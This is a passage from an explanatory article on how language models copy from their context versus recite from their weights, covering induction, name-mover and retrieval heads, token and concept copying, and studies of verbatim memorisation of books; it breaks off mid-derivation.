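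Saanum and colleagues studied the same ability with a text whose narrator sees the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then mentions the Alamo again and says how much they liked "San". A basic induction head has two equally good matches for "San", one followed by "Antonio" and the other by "Francisco". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one head in an early layer attended about equally to both continuations, while another in a later layer favoured "Antonio".

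An induction head may depend on a previous-token head that passes on more than the identity of the previous token. Saanum and colleagues used random sequences in which the same tokens recurred in different orders, and removed a previous-token head in the layer just before an induction head. The induction head still found tokens that had followed earlier matches, but it could hardly tell which one belonged to the current pattern. If the removed head had passed on only the identity of the last token, the induction head should have lost its ability to find those tokens. The removed head must therefore have been passing on information about the wider context.

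In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a tool for exploring attention heads to study what induction heads match in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They describe the model's internal vectors as combinations of features, directions that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. Induction heads in early layers often copied what had followed an exact match, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. Some linked words across languages, and others linked opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

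One head matched rhymes. At the end of the word "gleam" in a poem, it attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. In the strongest pair, the query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The copying itself was literal, since the head attended to a line break and promoted another line break as the next token.

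The prefix-matching score doesn't detect this kind of matching, because it counts only identical tokens. But a head can do both kinds. Olsson and colleagues found one in their largest model that scored 0.94 on random sequences and also handled lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird", each followed by a number indicating its type. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mostly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to lines of the right type. The same model had a head that helped to translate, so the word it promoted could differ from the one it read.

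### An imperfect pointer

When induction heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones, the model's weights determine which tokens count as similar. For example, the model has to learn from its training data that "dream" rhymes with "gleam". If the heads matched only identical tokens, the weights would supply only a search procedure that treats all words alike.

In the San Antonio example, the story connects the Alamo with San Antonio, but Saanum and colleagues note that the model could also have learned this connection in training. If the story left the connection out, a model might still attend to "Antonio" because it learned in training where the Alamo is. It would be using a stored fact to choose between two words in its context. This would still be pointing, because replacing "Antonio" in the story with an invented name could change the output to that name. But the swap might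 also break the link with the Alamo, so it would be hard to interpret the result if the model didn't output the invented name.

The line break after "gleam" is harder to classify. A model that has learned how poems look can produce a line break from its weights, so the earlier line may mainly provide evidence that this line is finished. In that case, the head copies a token the model could have written anyway, and the context provides the timing.

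Soft matching creates a different problem for the swap test. In the table's example, changing the token after the full match would move 58% of the circuit's prediction to the new token, but changing the token after one of the partial matches would move only about 8%. If the same word followed all four partial matches, it would get 31% of the prediction in total, and the tester would have to replace all four copies to move that share, as with any repeated word.

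## Pointing by meaning and role

An induction head needs something in the text to occur twice, and often nothing useful does. If a letter mentions the landlord's name once and someone asks a model who owns the flat, the words leading up to the answer may not appear before the name in the letter, so the model has to find the name by its role there.

### Name movers

The best-known example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". A basic induction head would copy "the" instead, because that word followed the only earlier "to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, finds the answer. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model assigned a higher probability to the correct name than to the repeated one in 99.3% of cases.

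The model works by elimination. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has already occurred. Some of these are induction heads, which here signal a repetition instead of predicting the next token. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use that signal to change the queries of the name-mover heads, which makes the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the logit of the name they attend to.

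Name movers copy names in general. Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through these heads' value and output matrices, and the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was below 20%. The name movers would also copy "John" if they attended to it, so the heads that steer their attention determine which of the two names they copy.

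The full circuit has 26 heads. Surprisingly, two of them lower the logit of the name they attend to, and others copy the name only after researchers remove the regular name movers.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses something close to a swap test inside the model to check whether heads that promote the repeated name, which is the wrong answer in this task, copy that name or only react to the repetition. The experiment replaces the value vector at the name's first occurrence but leaves every token unchanged, so only a head that copies should switch to the new name. The paper treats this intervention as its direct causal evidence that the heads copy.

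### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that do this job in long documents. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only the sentence could answer. One such sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They counted a head as copying a token when its strongest attention fell on a token in the hidden sentence and the model was writing that same token. With $k$ for the tokens of the hidden sentence and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copied, the retrieval score is

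$$R_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

so a head that copies nine tokens out of ten scores 0.9. Only 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1.

When Wu and colleagues switched off all these retrieval heads, the model gave a made-up answer, recommending the Golden Gate Bridge. When they switched off only some, its answer included the sandwich but left out the park. Switching off the same number of other heads did much less damage.

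Without its retrieval heads, Mistral-7B did only slightly worse at answering exam questions directly, presumably because it drew on its weights. It did much worse when it wrote out its reasoning first, because it overlooked information in the question. This fits the division between pointing and continuing. However, some of the tests were mathematics problems, and a model of this size probably solves few of those without written steps, so its accuracy on direct answers could not fall much.

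A high score can't show that a head finds things by their role, because an ordinary induction head can supply the rest of the hidden sentence and score highly once the model has written the first words. The score also requires the head to attend to the exact token the model writes. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score may therefore miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases a passage. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still defines retrieval heads by this score.

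### Position, label and direct pointer

Retrieval is harder when a text contains several items of the same kind, as in "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can find "tea". It can use position and take the food or drink from the fourth pair. In the lexical mechanism, it uses "Tim" as a label and takes whatever belongs with it. In the reflexive mechanism, it works out at an earlier step which word is the answer and keeps a direct pointer to that word.

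To separate these, they ran the model on a second text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the vector at the last position into the run on the original text, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's answer after this change shows what the vector contained.

| Information in the copied vector | Answer in the original text |
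|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| Label: Ann | ale |
| Direct pointer: pie | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 groups. In Gemma-2-2b, position almost entirely determined the answer when it indicated the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the model's information about position was imprecise there. The model relied more on labels and direct pointers in the middle, where they are more precise than position.

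The direct pointer makes sense for a question such as "Who loves tea?" In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because the model can attend only to earlier positions, so "tea" can't serve as a label on "Tim". The model has to collect the information at "tea", where both words are available, and use it to get back to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether the vector was a pointer or the answer itself, already retrieved. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. When they copied the vector from the second text to the original at the same layer as before, the model did not output "cod". When they copied it one layer later, the model did. So at the earlier layer the vector held something that could find a word in the text but could not produce one by itself.

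The three mechanisms add up in the logits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues predict the logit of the item in group $i$ as

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups indicated by position, label and pointer. The brackets equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, this formula matched Gemma's actual probabilities with a score of 0.95. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every item was equally likely.

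The mixture depends partly on how a model encodes word order. Many transformers use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Some newer models vary this encoding between layers or omit it from some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) compared 22 models and found that all 13 with the same rotary encoding in every layer relied more on position than any of the nine that vary it or omit it from some layers. Position accounted for 65% of the lookups they could classify in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in a small Gemma-4 model.

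These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined small models that differed only in their attention layers. Removing position information from the layers that read the whole context cut the ratio of positional lookups to the other two kinds from 0.30 to 0.14. Even the ordinary version mostly used labels on this task, so position encoding is only one influence. Removing the position information also made the models better at finding several relevant items in a long text but worse at distinguishing similar labels.

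All three mechanisms are ways of pointing, because the model takes the item from the context. This is true even when the model points to the wrong place and takes its answer from the neighbouring pair.

### Two routes for copying

After a model finds an item, it still has to reproduce that item, and a word may consist of several tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) argues that models do this in two ways at once. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word.

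To find concept heads, they used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", a bird whose name splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The first prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". In the second prompt, they replaced everything in the first half, so the model had no "waxwing" to copy. They then took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second. A head that carries only the next token would help to predict "w", while one that carries the whole word should also help to predict "ax" one step later.

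With $c_2$ for the second token of a word, the concept copying score of head $h$ is the average over many words of

$$p(c_2 \mid \text{output of } h \text{ inserted}) - p(c_2 \mid \text{nothing inserted})$$

For token heads, the team replaced the word with random tokens and measured the change in the next token's probability. The two rankings had little overlap.

Single heads had small effects. In Llama-2-7b, inserting the output of the strongest concept head raised the probability of the second token by only 0.11 percentage points on average. The scores are therefore more useful for finding candidate heads than for proving what they do.

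The heads' attention supports this interpretation. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". A model has processed the whole word only at its last token, so the word's meaning should be available there.

The main evidence comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and the first nine entries of a matching list, in which the words were copied, translated, or replaced by synonyms or antonyms. The models had to supply the tenth entry. For nonsense copying, the list contained random tokens. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b when the team replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages.

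| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Translation | Little change | Large drop |
| Synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words when either the concept heads or the token heads are ablated, because the other set can copy them. It needs the token heads to copy nonsense, which has no meaning for the concept heads to carry, and the concept heads to translate, because a translation shares few tokens with the original.

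With 32 token heads removed, the models began to paraphrase sentences they were supposed to repeat. Llama-2-7b shortened a sentence about rereading "my comments to his lines", changing that phrase to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b turned a four-line Python loop into a single line that did the same thing. The concept heads presumably still supplied the meaning, and the model put it into wording it had learned in training. Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, in which people with brain injuries may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

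They also tested whether the concept heads carry a word in any particular language. They took the outputs of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish for "child" into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote "child" in Chinese. So the heads had supplied the meaning, and something else had set the language. (Function-vector heads did the opposite, changing the language and keeping the word.)

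The two routes are less distinct in some models. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed nonsense copying. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the routes may not have separated fully because Pythia was trained on far less text. The division was also weaker for single-token words, where copying the token is nearly the same as copying the word.

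### Exact names in Qwen3-8B

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar distinction in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, by blocking attention to a name instead of removing heads. The researchers gave the model short prompts that stated a name, such as Einstein, and then asked for it. They used two interventions.

The "genie-in-a-bottle" intervention limits the model's access to the name to a few consecutive layers. The team runs the prompt up to the start of that window and saves the vector at the name. They let the last position read this vector only within the window. Then they move the last position's vector into a run whose prompt has a different word in place of the name, and run the remaining layers. If the model outputs "Einstein", those few layers were enough to extract it.

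Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and access to the name in a window of layers within the first half was never enough. Access around layer 20 or near the end often was, but access around layer 24 contributed little. Blocking attention to the name in eight layers at a time gave matching results. Errors were rare when the blocked layers were in the first half, and most common when they were just past the middle or at the end.

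The other intervention, "attention lobotomy", cuts selected connections between positions. He and colleagues set the attention from some tokens to the name to zero after softmax, which leaves the attention to everything else unchanged. They stopped all the surrounding words from attending to the name, but let the last position attend to both the name and those words. The name was still there to copy, but almost half the time the model identified the person by another form of the name, such as "George" for Orwell.

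The surrounding words don't seem to hold another copy of the name. When the last position could read them but not the name, almost every answer was wrong. Adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" led to more correct answers, but adding "a human" or a false description hardly helped. In two of the five prompts, the surrounding words instead affected how strongly the last position attended to the name. When their access was blocked, that attention fell sharply and the model often answered incorrectly, in one case choosing "Mouse" from a list that contained "Nobel". Restoring the attention to its normal strength brought back the right person in almost every case.

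These results come from one model, five short prompts and 100 names, all famous. Fame matters because a model can answer "George" only if its weights connect Orwell with that first name. The genie-in-a-bottle results are narrower still. They use only single-token names and exclude prompts on which blocking the surrounding words' access to the name was already enough to make the model fail. They also count "George" as a success, so they show where the model can extract a person's identity, not where it gets the exact spelling.

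### Finding things far back

Oskin found that some heads in Mistral-7B copy from places that share no preceding word with the current text, but the finding has limits. It comes from cases where the heads beat a word-matching rule. These cases have little overlap by construction, and nobody counted how often other possible sources also shared no word. The comparison also included only places where the current token had occurred before, so the heads may use a shared token to find the candidates and the scene or person to choose among them.

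The sources were typically about a hundred tokens back. Over much longer distances, models mostly failed to find an item by meaning. Oskin hid a seven-digit code under a keyword in a long text, along with three similar codes, and asked for it either by the keyword or by a description that shared no content word with it. Such a description might say "the pet" where the text says "the cat". With the code 1,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B correctly answered 95% of the questions that used a description. At about 32,000 tokens, it correctly answered 6 of 81, compared with 72 of 81 when the question used the keyword. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 0 of 82 by description and 77 of 82 by keyword.

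The models did much better when they first wrote the name of the thing described. Mistral-7B's score rose from 9 to 56 out of 81. The model could work out the keyword from the description and then use that exact word to look up the code.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that lookup by label became weaker in Gemma-2-2b when they put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups in a list. This seems to conflict with Oskin's result, but their lists had 20 competing groups while Oskin's texts had four codes, and the models were different. An exact word probably works well at a distance as long as few other passages compete for the same question.

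### When the weights supply the wording

If a model answers "George" to a prompt that says "Orwell", the context determines the person, but the word comes from the weights. By a strict definition based on tokens, this is continuing, like writing "France" after "Paris". It still feels closer to pointing, because "George" and "Orwell" refer to the same man, while Paris and France are different places. A paraphrase also feels closer to pointing, because most of its information comes from one sentence in the context, even though some of its words don't.

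When a model seems to point at a meaning in its context, that meaning may also come from training. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, gave models texts in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", and tested which pronoun the models would use for the technician. "They" is correct, "she" is the most recent pronoun, and "he" is the stereotype. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the stated pronoun and the stereotype reach the output through the same concept-copying heads, and the most recent pronoun through token-copying heads. If so, activity in the concept heads doesn't show whether the model is following the text or its training. The evidence for a shared route is indirect, though, and rests mainly on an overlap between internal vectors. Also, in the paper's example of how the team found the concept heads,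 the stated pronoun is "he", which is also the stereotype.

A made-up word separates the two kinds of copying better. Token heads can copy a string the model has never seen, while concept heads can deliver only a meaning that the weights can put into words, so copying nonsense fails without the token heads. It therefore seems best to say that the model finds the meaning by pointing and the wording by continuing.

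Even when a model repeats a word exactly, such as "windowpane", the concept heads may bring the meaning from the context while the weights supply the spelling. The word would pass the swap test, which shows that the context determined which word the model wrote, but not whether the model copied its tokens or spelled it from memory.

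## How a model continues a memorised passage

Continuing is easiest to study when a model reproduces a passage that isn't in its context. For example, someone types the opening words of a novel, and the model writes the rest of the first sentence and then the second. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word, given its beginning.

### The extraction test

Researchers usually test for memorisation by splitting a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 32 or 50 tokens each. They give the model the prefix and have it generate the most probable token at each step. If the output matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as memorised.

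This gives only a yes or a no, and one wrong token turns a yes into a no. A model that picks its tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, might still write the suffix in one attempt out of three. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a study that appeared at the COLM conference in 2026, therefore calculated the probability of the whole suffix. For a passage $z$ with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $j$ tokens, it is

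$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} p(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1})$$

To find this number, a researcher runs the model once on the full passage and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to each correct next token. This avoids sampling thousands of outputs.

Cooper and colleagues used suffixes of 50 tokens and counted a passage as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. If every token has a probability of 90%, $p_z$ is about 0.5%, which meets the threshold, but at 80% per token it falls to about 0.001%. For unfamiliar text, where the right token might typically get 10%, $p_z$ would be $10^{-50}$.

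### Two hundred books

The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. Cooper and colleagues picked 100 at random and chose another 100, including popular novels and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 models whose weights are public. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, using the first half of each window as the prefix and the second as the suffix. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

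Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. But it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. The table shows coverage when the suffix has to reach a higher probability than 0.1%. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

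| Book | Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| *Harry Potter* | Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on both books, so training on a text doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce it. Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, and people quote and copy popular books widely online.

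Every window begins with 50 correct tokens, so high coverage doesn't mean that a model can recite a book from start to finish. Cooper and colleagues tested this with *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it write 50 tokens at a time, using a search that keeps the eight most probable continuations at each step. The context held at most 3,000 tokens, and the program dropped the oldest as new ones arrived. When the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter, the program inserted the next chapter heading. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

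A longer prefix often reveals more memorised text. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A control experiment by Cooper and colleagues suggests that this happens because a longer prefix is a better cue, rather than because it contains more text to copy. They ran the same procedure on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training had ended. With prefixes of up to 800 tokens, the model's chance of generating any given suffix was below one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations.

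### Text that only looks memorised

Text that matches the training data can also come from the prompt. Cooper (2026) gives the simplest case in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. If someone asks a chatbot to repeat the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and includes the sentence in the request, the answer matches the book, but the chatbot is pointing, which means it copies the sentence from the prompt.

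Cooper mainly criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that models with extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the tested passages, and the measure counted matches as short as five words. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions "a hobbit named Frodo", his companion Sam and a decision "to go down to the marsh". A capable model could turn this into "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imaginary book. The names and the marsh come from the context, and ordinary grammar can supply the rest.

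The paper removed runs of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but this match contains no such run. Researchers normally require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to rule out coincidences. Cooper's objection doesn't undermine the longest matches, since no summary could account for a run of about 460 words. But it means the coverage figure can't be interpreted without a test on books the models had never seen, which the paper didn't include.

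Even a proper extraction test, with no summary in the prompt, can count a passage as memorised when the model completed it using other abilities. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) looked at passages that Pythia 6.9B had apparently memorised although they were rare in its training data. Of these, 54% followed a template, and the prompt usually contained the parts that varied. Another 21% were variants of other texts, with differences such as spacing or punctuation, so the text was more common in the training data than the count suggested. A further 17% were upward-counting sequences or repeated text, and the remaining 8% combined common patterns according to a rule in the prompt. The model could complete some of these passages before it had been trained on them.

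Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for the same difference in the model's attention. They used passages from the training data of three Pythia models, which could write the next 32 tokens of a passage after reading the first 32. They labelled a passage "guess" if the prefix largely determined the suffix, for instance through repetition, and "recall" otherwise. They treated the attention weights as images and trained small image-recognition networks to tell guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages apart. The lowest $F_1$ score for any of the three classes was 89% (100% is perfect), compared with 65% for an earlier scheme with four classes. The gap remained after Dentan and colleagues allowed for the greater difficulty of sorting into four classes.

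In guessed passages, the networks relied mostly on attention in the lower layers, where diagonal stripes linked the suffix to similar text in the prefix. In recalled passages, they relied on the upper layers, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. The stripes are unsurprising because the definition of a guess includes overlap between prefix and suffix, but the pattern for recall doesn't follow from the definition in the same way. Dentan and colleagues didn't alter any attention, so their maps show where the two kinds of passage differ, but not which connections are necessary.

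A model can therefore pass the extraction test using any of the ways of producing a token. If the suffix repeats a list from the prefix, the model can copy it by pointing. If the passage is a column of rising numbers, the model can compute the next one. The text has to come from the weights only if the model recalls it.

### The prefix as a trigger

To find out how much of a recitation depends on memory of the passage, Huang and colleagues trained two copies of a small Pythia model on nearly identical data. Only one copy's data included a set of new passages, repeated until the model could recite them. The other copy still correctly predicted about 25% of the recited tokens from general knowledge of language.

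They then tested which recited tokens depended on the prefix. They replaced the model's internal vector at one prefix position at a time with a vector from unrelated text, and checked whether the next token stayed the same. Some tokens changed, but others stayed the same under every replacement because they depended on words the model had written after the prefix. For example, a closing bracket might depend on the opening one, and the object of a sentence on its verb. The share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the recitation went on, and no single prefix position held the whole passage.

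Huang and colleagues also copied internal vectors from the reciting model into the other model. This could make the other model write the next one or two tokens of a passage it had never seen, but almost never the next four. When the transfer produced a memorised token, the other model's own attention or MLP layer could usually do the same job as the reciting model's. A model could recite even with its attention patterns frozen as general training had left them, so it doesn't have to learn new attention patterns for each passage it memorises.

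Earlier in 2024, Stoehr and colleagues had traced memorised paragraphs in GPT-Neo 125M, another small model, partly to one attention head near the bottom of the network. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) describes this head as attending to rare tokens. That would make sense if the head helps trigger recall, since an unusual name identifies a passage far better than "the" does. However, Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' study were computer code, whose strict syntax makes the next token easier to guess, so the head may matter less for recalling ordinary prose.

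Lasy and colleagues tested whether starting a recitation and continuing it depend on the same parts of the same small model. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recited perfectly and shortened each prefix until the recitation failed. At that point, whether the model follows the memorised text depends on a single token. For instance, an article about a South Korean fencer has a full stop after "fencer", but with the shortened prefix the model preferred "who".

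The team then searched about 32,000 connections between attention heads and MLPs for the ones that mattered most. They found a set of 141 for starting the recitation and a set of only 14 for keeping to the memorised text. Disrupting the 141 connections also stopped recitations that had already begun, and accuracy on the next memorised token fell from 97% to about 13%. The 14 connections reproduced only about 40% of the effect when the team tested them on starting a recitation. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit triggers the use of a memorised passage, while the passage itself is spread through the model.

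The idea fits Huang and colleagues' results, but the evidence for the trigger is weak. To find the starting circuit, the team compared the fencer's article with other biographies in which the model wrote the same full stop without reciting anything. The 141 connections may just carry whatever makes a full stop likely. One example for the other circuit has "hockey" after "field", which any model of English would predict. Both circuits also failed when the team replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the matched examples. On other kinds of text, the 14 connections could block recitation but rarely cause it. In code, they raised accuracy on the memorised token only from about 10% to 13%.

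### Removing attention heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off as many attention heads as they could without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They gave each head an on-off switch and trained the switches while leaving the model's weights unchanged. They then counted how many known memorised passages the model could still reproduce. The table gives the results for prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text not used to train the switches.

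| Model | Heads removed | Passages recited, before and after | Perplexity, before and after | Perplexity with random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 and 473 | 10.08 and 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 and 2,875 | 7.56 and 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 and 3,500 | 6.90 and 6.73 | 17.20 |

GPT-2-XL lost 91.5% of its recitations and became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text. Removing the same number of heads at random stopped about as many recitations but ruined the model. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the switches on a different task, predicting the last word of a story passage, they got a different set of heads. Recitation fell again, though by less, and accuracy on the task hardly changed. Recitation therefore doesn't seem to depend on one small group of heads.

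The fall looks smaller when measured per token. A suffix counts only if all 32 tokens are right. If errors were independent, a model that got each token right 92.6% of the time would complete about 8.5% of the suffixes, the share that remained in GPT-2-XL. So the pruned model may still retain most of each passage and get only one or two tokens wrong. The evidence on general ability is also narrow, because each set of switches was tested on the kind of text used to train it. Nobody tested whether the pruned models could still answer questions or copy a name from a document.

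Before pruning, the models' predictions were far more confident in memorised passages than in other text. In GPT-2-XL, the top token's logit was on average 7.7 above the runner-up's in memorised passages, or odds of about 2,200 to 1, and only 2.0 above it elsewhere. Heads also put nearly all their attention on a single position 1.8 times as often in memorised passages as in other text. Pruning halved the logit margin in memorised passages, to 3.9, and barely changed it elsewhere. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that these are correlations. They also didn't separate recalled passages from guessed ones. Induction heads attend sharply to single positions when text repeats, so some of the passages the model could no longer reproduce after pruning may have been repetitive ones that it had been completing by pointing.

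### Recalling a single fact

When a model writes "France" after "Paris is the capital of", it also takes a word from its weights, but it needs only one such step. Much of the work on factual recall concerns the MLP layers, and their structure fits the definition of continuing well. The MLP formula can be rewritten as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = b_2 + \sum_i a_i(h)\,w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a vector that belongs to neuron $i$, and $a_i(h)$ is a number that measures how strongly the neuron responds to the current vector $h$. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its response. Training has fixed the vector, and the context determines only the size and sign of the response. In an attention head that copies, by contrast, the vector depends on the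 token the head reads.

The companion piece by the same two researchers at Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely in two unrelated facts: the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neither prompt has to contain "John" for this to happen.

One neuron is rarely enough to recall a fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found small sets of neurons that carry out a single step, such as identifying a city's state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

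Reciting a passage resembles a long chain of such recalls, in which each new token joins the cue for the next. Like a fact, a passage can be recalled from different prompts. Huang and colleagues tested methods meant to make GPT-Neo 125M forget particular passages. With the original prompts, two of the methods left the model able to recite 22% of the passages in full. When the team also tried prompts that started at a slightly different place or used similar words, the figure rose to 56%. Using about a thousand variants per passage gave the model many more chances to succeed, but the extra successes show that those passages were still in the weights.

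### Why recitation still needs the context

Recitation, like pointing, depends on attention to the context at every step. To write "Privet Drive" in the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, a model has to attend to the words it has just written, "of number four".

But the context is only a cue here. If someone changes "four" to "nine" in the prefix, the model may still write "Privet Drive", or it may write something else. The number helps cue the passage, but the model doesn't copy "Privet" from it, because the street name comes from the weights. Pruning attention heads can stop a recitation by blocking the cue, even if the weights still store the passage.

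After a name's first mention in a passage, a reciting model can get it from either the context or its weights. "Dursley", for example, appears many times in the first chapter. Suppose someone replaced every "Dursley" in the prefix with "Jones". If the model carried on with the original sentences but used "Jones", it would be continuing the sentences and pointing to the name. If it went back to "Dursley", it would be using the name from its weights instead of the one in the context, as a model does when it gives the well-known answer to a puzzle that someone has altered. Ordinary extraction tests leave the name unchanged, so they don't show which source the model used.

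The same applies to Llama 3.1 70B's recitation of the whole book. After the first 3,000 tokens, the model's input was only text it had generated, apart from the inserted chapter headings. It could copy a name from a few pages back, but that name had first come from its weights.

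## How each mode arises in training

A model that recites *Harry Potter* and also copies a stranger's name from a letter learned both abilities from a single objective. Ordinary training has no labels that mark a token as copied or recalled. It only lowers the loss at each position:

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

Training rewards pointing when text repeats within a document and continuing when the same text appears in many documents. Suppose a news article quotes a witness named Brandvold five times, and the name occurs nowhere else in the training data. When the model first reads the article, it has learned nothing about the name, so it can predict the second mention well only by copying the first. A software licence appears only once in each file, so there is no earlier copy to point to, but thousands of files contain the same wording, and a model that stores it predicts all of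 them better. In both cases, raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 50% lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.7.

Repeats within a text are common. In the 41.7 billion tokens of training text in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. A model that knows English can predict some of these tokens without copying, because they complete common word pairs.

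The two modes can also compete for training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

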